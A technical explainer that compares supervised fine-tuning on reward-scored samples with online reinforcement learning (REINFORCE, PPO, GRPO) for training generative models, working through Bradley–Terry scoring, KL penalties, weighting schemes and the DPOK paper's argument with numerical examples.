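# Supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning as ways to use a reward model

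## Two ways to train with one reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a generative model's output and returns a score, higher for better outputs. Developers use these scores to improve text and image generators after their initial training, mostly for goals that people can recognise in an output but cannot express as a formula. One way to use the scores is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer samples a large batch of outputs, scores them once, and trains the generator to reproduce the ones that scored well. The other is online reinforcement learning (online RL), in which sampling and scoring continue throughout training. The generator produces some outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the generator before it produces the next outputs.

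A developer who has a generator and a reward model has to choose between supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised fine-tuning is simpler to run because all the scoring is done before training starts, and the developer can look through the dataset first. Online RL keeps the reward model running during training. In *DPOK*, a paper on fine-tuning text-to-image models, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) argued that the two methods should produce different results even with the same reward model, and that online RL should gain more from a reward model whose scores stay accurate on outputs unlike those it learned from. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the reward model.

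### The terms, on one small example

Suppose that when an image generator is given the prompt "a green rabbit", 10% of its images show a green rabbit and the other 90% show a brown rabbit on green grass.

The *policy* is the generator being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. For one prompt, it might produce a green rabbit 10% of the time and a brown one 90% of the time. The *reference model* is the generator as it was before this training. The two start out identical, and only the policy changes during training.

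*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For a prompt x and outputs y, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If training raises the share of green rabbits from 10% to 50%, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. The order of the two distributions matters, since averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's gives about 0.37. Developers often add a KL penalty to the training objective because, according to Fan and colleagues, a model trained on reward alone may overfit to it and lose more of its original skill than the reward justifies.

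*Best-of-N* means drawing N outputs for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. With the untrained generator and a reward model that prefers green rabbits, best-of-4 returns one about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and best-of-16 about 81%. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that best-of-N is a sampling technique that leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the extra sampling must be repeated for every request. Best-of-N also depends on what the generator can already produce. If green rabbits turned up once in a million images, sixteen draws would almost never include one. *Coverage* is how well a distribution or dataset includes the outputs that a better policy would produce.

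A sample is *on-policy* when the current policy generated it. Once the policy produces green rabbits half the time, about fifty of every hundred on-policy images show one. In a hundred images that the developer saved from the reference model, the count stays at about ten, however long training continues.

### How comparisons become scores

Few people could say whether a picture deserves a 0.7 or a 0.8, but most can say which of two pictures fits the prompt better. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs. A labeller sees two outputs for one prompt and picks one, and a statistical model from 1952, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the picks into scores. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives a formula that amounts to

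$$\Pr(\text{labeller picks } y_w \text{ over } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here r is the score, y_w the output that the labeller preferred, y_l the other one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If the green rabbit scores 1.5 and the brown one 0.5, the model predicts that a labeller will pick the green one about 73% of the time. Training adjusts r to make the labellers' picks as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all the pairs. This loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the green rabbit and 1.31 if they pick the brown one, so surprising picks change the scores more. For text, r is a large network, and according to the RLHF Book developers usually build it by fine-tuning a copy of the language model they want to improve.

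The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* shows this with a toy version. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary. This doesn't affect how outputs are ranked, but it can cause problems when a method multiplies by the score, as some supervised methods do.

The formula also assumes that a single number per output can account for people's choices. If it predicts that most people prefer A to B and B to C, it must predict that most prefer A to C. The RLHF Book lecture points out that preferences over complicated outputs can be intransitive and vary with context and framing, so the fit is approximate even on the pairs the labellers saw. For an output unlike any in those pairs, the score is an extrapolation. A reward model *generalises* when such extrapolations are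 good.

Some tasks need no learned reward. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. Such a program is called a *verifier*. Its score is exact for any output, though it only measures whether the final answer is correct.

### Which kind of supervised fine-tuning

"SFT" most often means training a language model on demonstrations, which are well-written answers to questions. This is the first step in the standard recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022 and that the RLHF Book describes. The developer then trains a reward model and runs reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against it. SFT on demonstrations uses no reward model, so it differs from the SFT method discussed here, and it usually comes before either of the methods being compared.

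Scored-data SFT uses the same loss function as SFT on human demonstrations, but the model itself writes the training outputs, and the reward model's scores determine which outputs are kept or how much weight each one gets. When an experiment finds that RL beats SFT on human demonstrations, the two methods differ both in who wrote the training outputs and in whether a reward model was used, so the result is little help in deciding how to use a reward model one already has.

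A developer can repeat scored-data SFT by sampling outputs, scoring them, fine-tuning on the best, and then sampling again from the improved model. Some researchers call this a form of RL because, over the rounds, it moves the model towards high-reward outputs, as RL does. Commenters on LessWrong disputed the label under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, who had worked on the early RLHF projects at OpenAI. One objected that fine-tuning on top-rated outputs has no credit assignment over time, so it can't identify which step in a long sequence earned the reward. But the commenter granted that REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, has much the same weakness. It raises the probability of every step in a high-scoring sequence, regardless of which steps earned the reward.

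The objector also argued that it matters how the ratings select outputs, which seems to me a more useful point than the one about the label. Suppose everything that scores above 1 goes into the training set with equal weight. An output that scores 1.1 then counts as much as one that scores 3, and training does not push the model to improve beyond a typical accepted output. If the chance of acceptance instead keeps rising with the true reward, repeated rounds end with the model producing only the best outputs it has found. The objector eventually treated "online", "assigns credit to individual steps" and "converges to a sharp optimum" as separate properties that a method can have in any combination. That looks right for this comparison too. Fan and colleagues use the REINFORCE gradient for online RL, so their two methods hardly differ in credit assignment, and the main difference is whether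 the samples are fresh.

A practical disagreement lay behind the terminology. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly by supervised learning on highly rated samples, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano called the qualitative difference between the two models modest, citing head-to-head comparisons he had seen. Another commenter thought RLHF gave developers substantially more flexibility in what to train for. Neither had results from a controlled experiment to support their view.

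### The argument in DPOK

Fan and colleagues set the two methods side by side with the same reward model and list three differences.

The distribution that the model trains on comes first. Leaving out the KL terms, the two methods maximise

$$\text{online RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{scored-data SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\,]$$

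averaged over prompts. In the online objective the outputs y come from the policy, so the average itself shifts as the policy changes. In the supervised objective they come from the reference model and stay put, and the policy can only learn to imitate the good ones among them. Fan and colleagues express this in terms of support, the set of outputs with non-zero probability. The online method can find a distribution with "much different support" from the original, they write, whereas the supervised examples always lie inside the original support.

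Online RL can reach outputs that are too rare to appear in an SFT dataset, though these outputs are not strictly outside the reference model's support. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every string at least a tiny probability, and a penalty on KL(π ‖ π_ref) would become infinite for a policy that left the support. An output with a probability of one in a million will probably be missing from a dataset of 20,000 samples, so SFT gets no score for it. Online RL cannot reinforce an output it never samples either, but it can reach rare outputs in stages, since each update makes some neighbouring outputs common enough to appear in the next batch.

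The methods also compute the KL divergence on different samples and in opposite directions. Online RL measures KL(π ‖ π_ref) on fresh samples from the policy at every update, and the penalty works like an extra reward for staying close to the reference model. The supervised version measures KL(π_ref ‖ π) on the fixed dataset. Suppose the policy starts to put 5% of its probability on smeared, oversaturated images that the reference model produces once in a million draws, and the relative probabilities of all other images stay the same. The online KL is about 0.49. The supervised KL is about 0.05, and it would hardly change if the reference model produced the smeared images even more rarely, because they are practically absent from the dataset.

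Fan and colleagues also show that the supervised penalty amounts to adding a constant γ to every reward. Without the penalty, two images with scores of 2 and 1 get training weights in the ratio 2 to 1. With γ = 8, the ratio is 10 to 9, and the model comes close to copying the dataset indiscriminately. The constant therefore makes a large difference to reward-weighted SFT, even though it doesn't affect Bradley–Terry predictions. It doesn't affect the online objective's best policy either, because every score rises by the same amount.

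The remaining difference is which images the reward model evaluates, and the main inference rests on it. Scored-data SFT evaluates only the reference model's samples, while online RL evaluates whatever the policy currently produces. For example, after some training the policy may begin to generate green rabbits with natural-looking fur, which the reference model practically never did. If the reward model correctly gives these images high scores, online RL can use that information at the next update. The supervised run cannot, because it never applies the reward model to such an image. Fan and colleagues conclude that online optimisation "should derive greater benefit from the generalization ability of the reward model", and they expect it to reach a higher combined score of reward and KL penalty.

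This is a prediction from the structure of the two objectives. The experiments did find higher reward scores for online RL, but they used a single reward model, so they could not show that generalisation was the cause.

### What kind of reward it is

How much all this matters depends on how the scores behave on outputs that the reference model rarely or never produced.

An exact reward, such as a verifier for arithmetic answers, is as reliable on unfamiliar outputs as on familiar ones, so reward generalisation is not an issue. Online RL may still do better, but the advantage would have to come from its new samples, which can include correct solutions that the original dataset lacked.

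Fan and colleagues have in mind a learned reward that generalises, meaning the reward model also correctly ranks outputs the labellers did not compare. Online RL can use this ability, while a fixed dataset leaves most of it unused.

The same reasoning gives the opposite result when a learned reward fails on new outputs. Online RL then trains on wrong scores and tends to favour outputs that are scored too high, because its objective is to raise the score. This is the start of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Scored-data SFT has some protection, because most of the reward model's errors are on outputs outside the dataset. Developers often cannot tell in advance whether a learned reward will be accurate on new outputs. They usually check its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but if those pairs came from the reference model, high accuracy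 shows only that the scores are good on outputs like the reference model's, which is where both methods start.

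## Supervised fine-tuning on a scored dataset

In scored-data SFT, the developer finishes sampling before scoring starts and finishes scoring before training starts. The steps are, in order:

1. Choose the prompts. Reusing the ones from the earlier training on demonstrations is simplest, though Lambert notes that this can cause some overfitting.
2. Draw M outputs for each prompt from the reference model. For language models, Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, suggests 10 to 30 or more, with the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied the outputs are) between 0.7 and 1.0. With too few outputs, luck decides much of the selection.
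3. Score every output once and store the scores.
4. Use the scores to discard some outputs or to give each one a weight.
5. Train a copy of the reference model on the result, with the same likelihood loss as in SFT on demonstrations.
6. Stop when a quality measure on held-out prompts no longer improves.

With w_i for the weight of the i-th stored output, the training step minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

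A filter is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. For a language model, log π is a sum over the words of the output and is easy to compute. Fan and colleagues trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. The exact probability of an image is impractical to compute for these models, so the researchers minimised an upper bound on the loss. They added noise to a stored image, trained the model to predict the clean image, and multiplied the squared error by the image's weight.

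Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used one of the simplest forms of the procedure. A student model worked on competition mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that had access to the answer. The researchers kept only the dialogues in which the student reached a correct solution and fine-tuned the student once on its own turns. Online RL with the same pass-or-fail reward improved the student much more.

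### Choosing a filter or a weight

A *threshold* keeps every output that scores above some value. This suits a verifier, which scores every output 0 or 1, so the cut-off is obvious. A learned reward has no natural cut-off, and using one threshold for all prompts is risky because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. An output that scores 2 on one prompt may therefore not be as good as an output that scores 2 on another.

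*Best-of-N per prompt* avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking within each prompt. It also gives every prompt the same number of training examples. However, it keeps the best output for a prompt even when all N are bad. Lambert compares it with taking the top K outputs from the whole pool, using an example with five prompts and four outputs each. Best-of-4 keeps one output from each prompt, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top five overall include two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth. Selecting from the whole pool raises the average score of the training set, but Lambert warns that it can favour easy prompts.

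Thresholds favour easy prompts too. If the reference model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, twenty samples of each give about eighteen training examples for the first and two for the second. The model then trains mostly on what it could already do. A cap of two examples per prompt would even this out but would discard about sixteen correct solutions. I expect the loss to be small when those solutions are near-copies of each other.

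*Weighting* uses the whole dataset but counts better outputs more. The simplest weight is the reward itself, which Fan and colleagues use in their supervised method. The weights must be positive, because training can lower the loss without limit by driving the probability of a negatively weighted output towards zero. Learned rewards, however, are often negative. For example, given the prompt "Four roses", the original image generator tended to produce pictures related to a whiskey brand, and its images averaged −0.52 on Fan and colleagues' reward model.

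*Exponential weights*, exp(r/β), are positive for any score. The constant β, called a temperature, sets how much more weight high scores get than low ones. These weights come from reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal (2007) described in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. They wanted robot arms to learn motor commands by trial and error, and considered gradient-based RL too slow for use on a running robot. In their method, the arm tries commands with random noise added, and a regression then fits the controller to those commands, giving the better ones more weight. The arm repeats this with the improved controller, whereas scored-data SFT does it once.

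In Peters and Schaal's problem, the reward was minus a cost with no upper limit, so adding a constant could not make it positive. They instead made the weight proportional to exp(−τ × cost). After each batch they reset τ to one over the weighted average cost, so the weighting grew steeper as the costs fell. In a one-dimensional example, learning was about four times as fast with this adjustment as with a fixed τ. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom learned to follow a figure-eight path after about two hours of training.

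*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) added a baseline by subtracting V, the average return expected in a given situation, so the weight becomes exp((r − V)/β). The baseline was crucial in the paper's experiments on simulated control tasks. With a generative model, the situation is the prompt, and V is the average score for that prompt. Subtracting V removes the per-prompt constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

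### What unlimited data would give

Each of these choices has a definite end point if the dataset is unlimited and the model can represent any distribution. For one prompt x, training then maximises the sum of π_ref(y|x) w(x,y) log π(y|x) over all outputs y. Define

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)$$

which is the reference distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. The objective can then be rewritten as

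$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\, w \log \pi \;=\; Z(x)\Big[\sum_y q \log q \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)\Big]$$

Only the KL term depends on π. Its minimum is zero, reached when π equals q, so training converges to q. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove this for weights equal to the reward. A real network may be unable to match q for every prompt at once. Training then converges to the closest distribution the network can represent, and the factor Z(x) makes errors count more on prompts with a high average weight. Rescaling the weights within each prompt removes that imbalance.

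For best-of-N, the limit is the distribution of the highest-scoring output among N draws. An output can be selected only if it is drawn, so best-of-N raises its probability by a factor of at most N.

The green rabbit example shows how much the choices differ. Suppose again that the reference model produces green rabbits 10% of the time, and that a green rabbit scores 1.5 and a brown one 0.5.

| Selection or weight | Limit of training for one prompt | Green rabbits |
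|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1 | π_ref restricted to accepted outputs | 100% |
| Best-of-4 | distribution of the best of four draws | 34% |
| r | π_ref · r, normalised | 25% |
| r + 8 | π_ref · (r + 8), normalised | 11% |
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | π_ref · exp(r/β), normalised | 23% |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | the same | 45% |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.25 | the same | 86% |

Weighting by the reward has a mild effect. If μ is the reference model's average reward on the prompt, the average after training is μ + Var(r)/μ, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's outputs. This follows from the proof by Štrupl and colleagues that each such update raises the expected reward whenever the scores vary. In the example, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

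The constant γ that Fan and colleagues add to the reward as their KL penalty makes the method milder still. The limit with weights r + γ is a mixture of two distributions:

$$q_\gamma = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\gamma}\; q_0 \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{\mu+\gamma}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here q_0 is the limit without the shift. With μ = 0.6 and γ = 8, the trained model is 7% reward-weighted model and 93% reference model, and green rabbits rise from 10% to only 11%. Fan and colleagues compare adjusting γ to adjusting the temperature β in reward-weighted regression. The comparison holds when both are increased, since a large γ and a large β both flatten the weights. But no positive γ can raise the share of green rabbits above 25%, while a small enough β can bring it arbitrarily close to 100%.

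Exponential weights have another property that matters for the whole comparison with online RL. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, give π_ref · exp(r/β), normalised, as the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the online objective with a KL penalty of strength β. With unlimited samples and a fully flexible model, scored-data SFT with exponential weights therefore reaches the same policy as perfectly optimized online RL. Any difference has to come from finite data or from the limits of the network and its training. The comparison in *DPOK* changes both the training method and the target policy. Its supervised method uses r as the weight, so even with infinite data it would reach a different policy from the one the online method aims for.

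Štrupl and colleagues warn that exponential transformations of the reward can change which policy is best. The exponential preserves the ranking of outputs if the reward model always gives the same output the same score, but it can change the ranking if scores vary by chance. Suppose one output scores 0 or 2 with equal probability and another always scores 1.2. With β = 0.5, their average weights are about 28 and 11, so training favours the first even though the second has the higher average score.

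A developer who prefers an unweighted dataset can reach the same limit by accepting each output with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score for the prompt. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Much of the literature on language models uses that name for best-of-N, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Liu and colleagues connect the two uses. As β approaches 0, only the highest-scoring outputs survive, and as β grows, everything is accepted. They read β as a measure of distrust in the reward model and choose it by validation results. Their own reward model agreed with the human choice on about 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of assistant replies, which is a fair reason not to rely on its top pick alone. (They used the accepted outputs to build preference pairs for a different loss, but the sampling step is the same.)

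### What a finite dataset changes

An output with probability p under the reference model is missing from M samples with probability

$$(1-p)^M \approx e^{-pM}$$

With M = 20,000 samples, an output with probability one in a million is missing 98% of the time, and one with probability one in 20,000 is missing 37% of the time. Datasets with many prompts have far fewer samples per prompt. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, thirty samples will contain no correct solution in about 74% of cases. No choice of weights can help in those cases, because there is no correct solution to give weight to.

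Good outputs can easily be this rare. If a prompt calls for twenty details, and the reference model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, then all twenty are right in about one output in a million (2⁻²⁰). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general problem, which is that rejection sampling accepts very few samples in high dimensions because the ratio between the target's probabilities and the sampler's often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

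The trained model can still go beyond its dataset. Suppose the developer keeps only outputs with at least fifteen of the twenty details right. About 400 of 20,000 outputs (2%) qualify, and on average they have 77% of the details right. If the network learns each detail separately, it will now get all twenty right about once in 200 outputs (0.77²⁰), although the dataset almost certainly had no such output. A similar effect may explain why Fan and colleagues' fine-tuned models matched the text better than the original model did on several prompts that contained new objects and were absent from training.

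The reward model plays no part in this kind of generalisation, because it never scores the new images during training. A developer can apply it to the trained model's outputs afterwards, as Liu and colleagues did to choose which saved version of the model to keep, but this only selects among models that training has already produced. It also gives little evidence about over-optimisation if the same reward model supplied the training scores, so human comparisons or a separate measure are a better basis for deciding when to stop training.

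Sharp weights cause a further loss. If a handful of outputs carry nearly all the weight, the dataset is in effect a small one. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals M when all weights are equal and 1 when a single output has all the weight. Take 1,000 rabbit images, 100 of them green. Weighting by r gives an effective size of 800. Exponential weights give about 422 with β = 0.5 and 135 with β = 0.25, and the number can't fall below 100 because all the green rabbits score the same.

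Real scores vary continuously, and then there is no such floor. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, exponential weights raise the average score by s²/β in the limit, and the effective size of a large dataset is M · exp(−s²/β²). For s = 1 and M = 20,000:

| β | Rise in average score, in standard deviations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 15,576 |
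| 1 | 1 | 7,358 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 366 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

Each further standard deviation shrinks the effective size of the dataset by a larger factor than the one before. Going from a rise of two to a rise of three leaves almost no effective data, and a larger M helps little because the loss is exponential. The effective size that a developer computes from the actual weights will often look larger than in the last two rows, because the dataset tends to lack the very rare outputs that would have received the largest weights. The remaining weights therefore look more even than they should.

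Peng and colleagues found that exponential weights occasionally became large enough to make the training gradients explode, so they capped the weights. The cap changes the result that training converges to, because all outputs whose weights would exceed it count equally, however high their reward. A larger β or a positive γ also evens out the weights. All three methods give up some improvement in reward to make the estimate depend less on a few lucky samples.

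### What the developer gets in return

Scoring happens before training, so it can be slow. The developer can use a reward model much larger than the generator, average the scores of several reward models, or run a long test suite on generated code. An online run would wait for such scores at every update. Liu and colleagues used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to score outputs from a 770-million-parameter generator. They point out that standard RLHF needs a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value model (a network that predicts future reward), and that memory therefore limits the models' size. In scored-data SFT, the developer can unload the reward model before training, which needs only the policy and the stored weights.

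The training is also easy to run. With positive weights, the likelihood loss for text has a lower bound, and its targets stay fixed as the model changes. Peng and colleagues describe policy-gradient methods as notoriously unstable, and say that their weighted regression adds only a few lines of code to standard supervised learning. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily use fewer samples than online reinforcement learning, since Fan and colleagues gave both methods the same number of images. But a developer can store the samples and scores and reuse them for many training runs, for instance to try several values of β.

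A scored dataset can be reused, so running a control experiment takes little extra compute. The code that accompanies Lambert's textbook trains one model on the highest-scoring solutions to grade-school maths problems and another on the same number of solutions picked at random from the same pool. If the first model is no better than the second, the reward model or the samples are not providing useful information. Without this control, a developer could credit the reward model with an improvement that came only from further training on the model's own outputs.

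People can also inspect the dataset before the generator is trained on it. With sharp weights, a few hundred outputs may carry most of the weight, and one person can look through those in a day. If many of the top-scoring images are oversaturated, or the top-scoring answers are just long, the developer can remove them, correct their scores or retrain the reward model.

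## Online reinforcement learning with the same reward model

An online run has no finished dataset for anyone to look through beforehand, because the policy writes new training samples after every update. Each pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Pick a batch of prompts and sample outputs for them from the current policy.
2. Score each output with the reward model.
3. Subtract a baseline from each score, usually the average score for that prompt. The difference is the output's *advantage*.
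4. Compute the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the expected score fastest, and combine it with the gradient of the KL penalty.
5. Change the parameters slightly in that direction, discard the samples and start again.

### From scores to an update

The policy gradient comes from differentiating the expected score. For one prompt x,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

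where the last step uses ∇π = π ∇log π. REINFORCE estimates this average from a batch. For each sampled output it computes the parameter change that would make the output more probable, multiplies that by the score, and averages the results. The derivative of r appears nowhere, so the scorer only has to return a number.

For a language model, log π is a sum over tokens (the word pieces that the model writes one at a time). Fan and colleagues get a similar sum for diffusion models by treating each denoising step as an action, though the reward model scores only the finished image. They chose not to differentiate through the whole denoising process because they considered that wasteful of memory and possibly unstable.

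Subtracting a baseline b(x) reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the average of b(x) ∇log π is b(x) times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total probability is always 1. Suppose the scores for a prompt all lie between 100 and 101, which can easily happen because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Without a baseline, every sample gets a strong push upwards, and only a difference of at most 1% in the weights distinguishes better samples from worse ones.

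Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO draws a group of G outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Cook and colleagues applied this to whole conversations, so a student model's first question to the teacher got the same credit as its final answer. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) can give each token its own advantage, but it needs a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy.

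Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which the outputs nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. With one correct answer in a group of 64, that answer's advantage is about 7.9, and with 32 correct answers it is 1. Lambert describes the trade-off. Some researchers drop the division because it biases training towards such prompts, but the prompts with a single success may be the ones that teach the model most. (A group with equal rewards gives no gradient at all.)

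### What low-scoring samples contribute

A sample that scores below its group's average has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less probable. SFT with positive weights instead gives a poor sample a small weight or none, and the sample loses probability only because others gain it.

Negative advantages make no difference in expectation at the start of training, because the baseline that creates them does not change the average gradient. They can matter with a finite batch. If six of eight answers contain the same mistake, GRPO directly lowers the probability of that mistake, while filtered SFT learns only from the two correct answers.

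Negative weights are much safer on fresh samples than on stored ones. In online RL, an output that has become rare stops appearing in the batches, so training stops pushing its probability down. On stored samples the push can continue, because the loss has no lower bound. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes catastrophic model failures caused by this. The simplest remedy in the paper is to delete the negative samples, which turns the method into reward-weighted SFT. The paper's own algorithm has a similar effect to online RL on older data. As Lambert explains, it multiplies each negative sample's gradient by the ratio of the sample's current probability to its original one, capped at 1, so the push weakens as the output becomes rarer.

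An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* gives some evidence that training on low-scoring samples helps. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed an online form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which also samples from the current policy but trains only on the correct answers and weights them equally. *DeepSeekMath* attributes the gap to GRPO's use of positive and negative weights of varying size. However, GRPO used a learned reward model and the other method used an answer check, so the negative weights may not account for the whole gap.

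The baseline also adapts to what the policy can already do. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that SFT on correct answers has an implicit baseline of zero, so it gives every correct answer the same, maximal advantage. The paper proposes using the model's current success rate as the baseline instead. A correct answer then gets a weight of 0.1 if the model solves the problem 90% of the time, and 0.9 if it solves the problem 10% of the time.

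### Applying the KL penalty

Developers can put the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. In the first case, the algorithm replaces each score with

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and treats the result as the reward. An output whose probability has risen tenfold since the start loses 2.3β points, and one whose probability has fallen tenfold gains as much. GRPO instead adds a KL estimate to the loss. For each token, with u for the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's, the estimate is u − log u − 1. Averaged over the policy's samples this gives the KL divergence, and unlike −log u it is never negative on a single sample.

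Diffusion models again need an approximation. Fan and colleagues penalise the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of final images. For efficiency, they keep only the gradient term for how an update changes each denoising step and leave out the term for how it changes which partly denoised images the generator produces.

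Some developers use no penalty. Lambert notes that many who train reasoning models against verifiers turn it off entirely.

### What the loop costs

Sampling continues throughout training, so the hardware has to alternate between the two or do both at once. Reasoning models make this harder because a single answer can be 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or longer, and one slow answer can leave most of the machines idle. According to Lambert, the common solution is to generate on some processors and train on others. The samples then come from a slightly outdated policy, so "online" training is in practice only nearly on-policy.

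PPO and GRPO correct for changes in the model since sampling with the ratio between an output's current probability and its probability when sampled. They also clip the ratio. If the limit is 20% and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10% when sampled, the update stops pushing the probability up once it passes 12%. *DeepSeekMath* makes only one update per round of sampling, so the ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect.

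The reward model has to score outputs quickly enough to keep up with sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and 64 outputs for each, so a single pass over the questions requires 9.2 million scores, too many for people to provide by hand. Even ten seconds of scoring per batch would delay a run of 5,000 updates by almost 14 hours.

The reward model also scores many outputs that nobody checks, and its designers may not have anticipated some of them. Lambert gives the example of answers that hit the length limit and stop in mid-sentence. A reward model trained on complete answers can score these unpredictably, so developers usually score only answers that end properly and give the others a fixed penalty. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, because the old reward model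 may no longer be good enough to supervise the new policy.

Online reinforcement learning has more settings to choose than SFT, including the group size, β, the clipping limit, the number of updates per batch, the type of baseline, and how to average over tokens. The last choice matters because, if each answer's loss is divided by its length, a token in a 500-token answer gets twice the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage. Longer wrong answers then receive a smaller penalty per token. Fan and colleagues list longer training, more tuning and more engineering among the difficulties of training on many prompts at once.

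Online reinforcement learning (RL) can take substantial compute for large language models. According to The RLHF Book, RL training took 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek R1, about 5% of the model's total compute, and four weeks on 200 GPUs for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

### Why the first step is the same

Reward-weighted SFT and online RL begin with the same update. Their gradients are

$$g_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big] \qquad\qquad g_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \,\big]$$

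The two expressions differ only in the distribution that the outputs come from. At the start of training the policy is the reference model (π_θ = π_ref), so they are equal. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the divergence between identical distributions is zero, its minimum, and so its gradient is zero in either direction of the KL. The constant γ that Fan and colleagues add to their supervised weights also has no effect on the first step, for the same reason that a baseline has none.

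The first step of supervised fine-tuning equals the policy gradient, on average, when each sample is weighted by its reward. If the developer filters by a threshold instead, the first step is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Weights of exp(r/β) give the policy gradient for a reward of exp(r/β), which points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for r when β is large. For diffusion models, the two are only approximately equal, because supervised fine-tuning adds fresh noise to stored images, while the policy gradient uses the generator's own denoising path.

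*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) similarly argues that, for mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions approximates the policy gradient. It assumes that correct and incorrect solutions have equal and opposite gradients at the steps of the solution where they differ. The first training step doesn't require this assumption, because with a reward of 1 or 0, wrong solutions contribute nothing to either gradient, and using +1 or −1 instead only doubles the average gradient.

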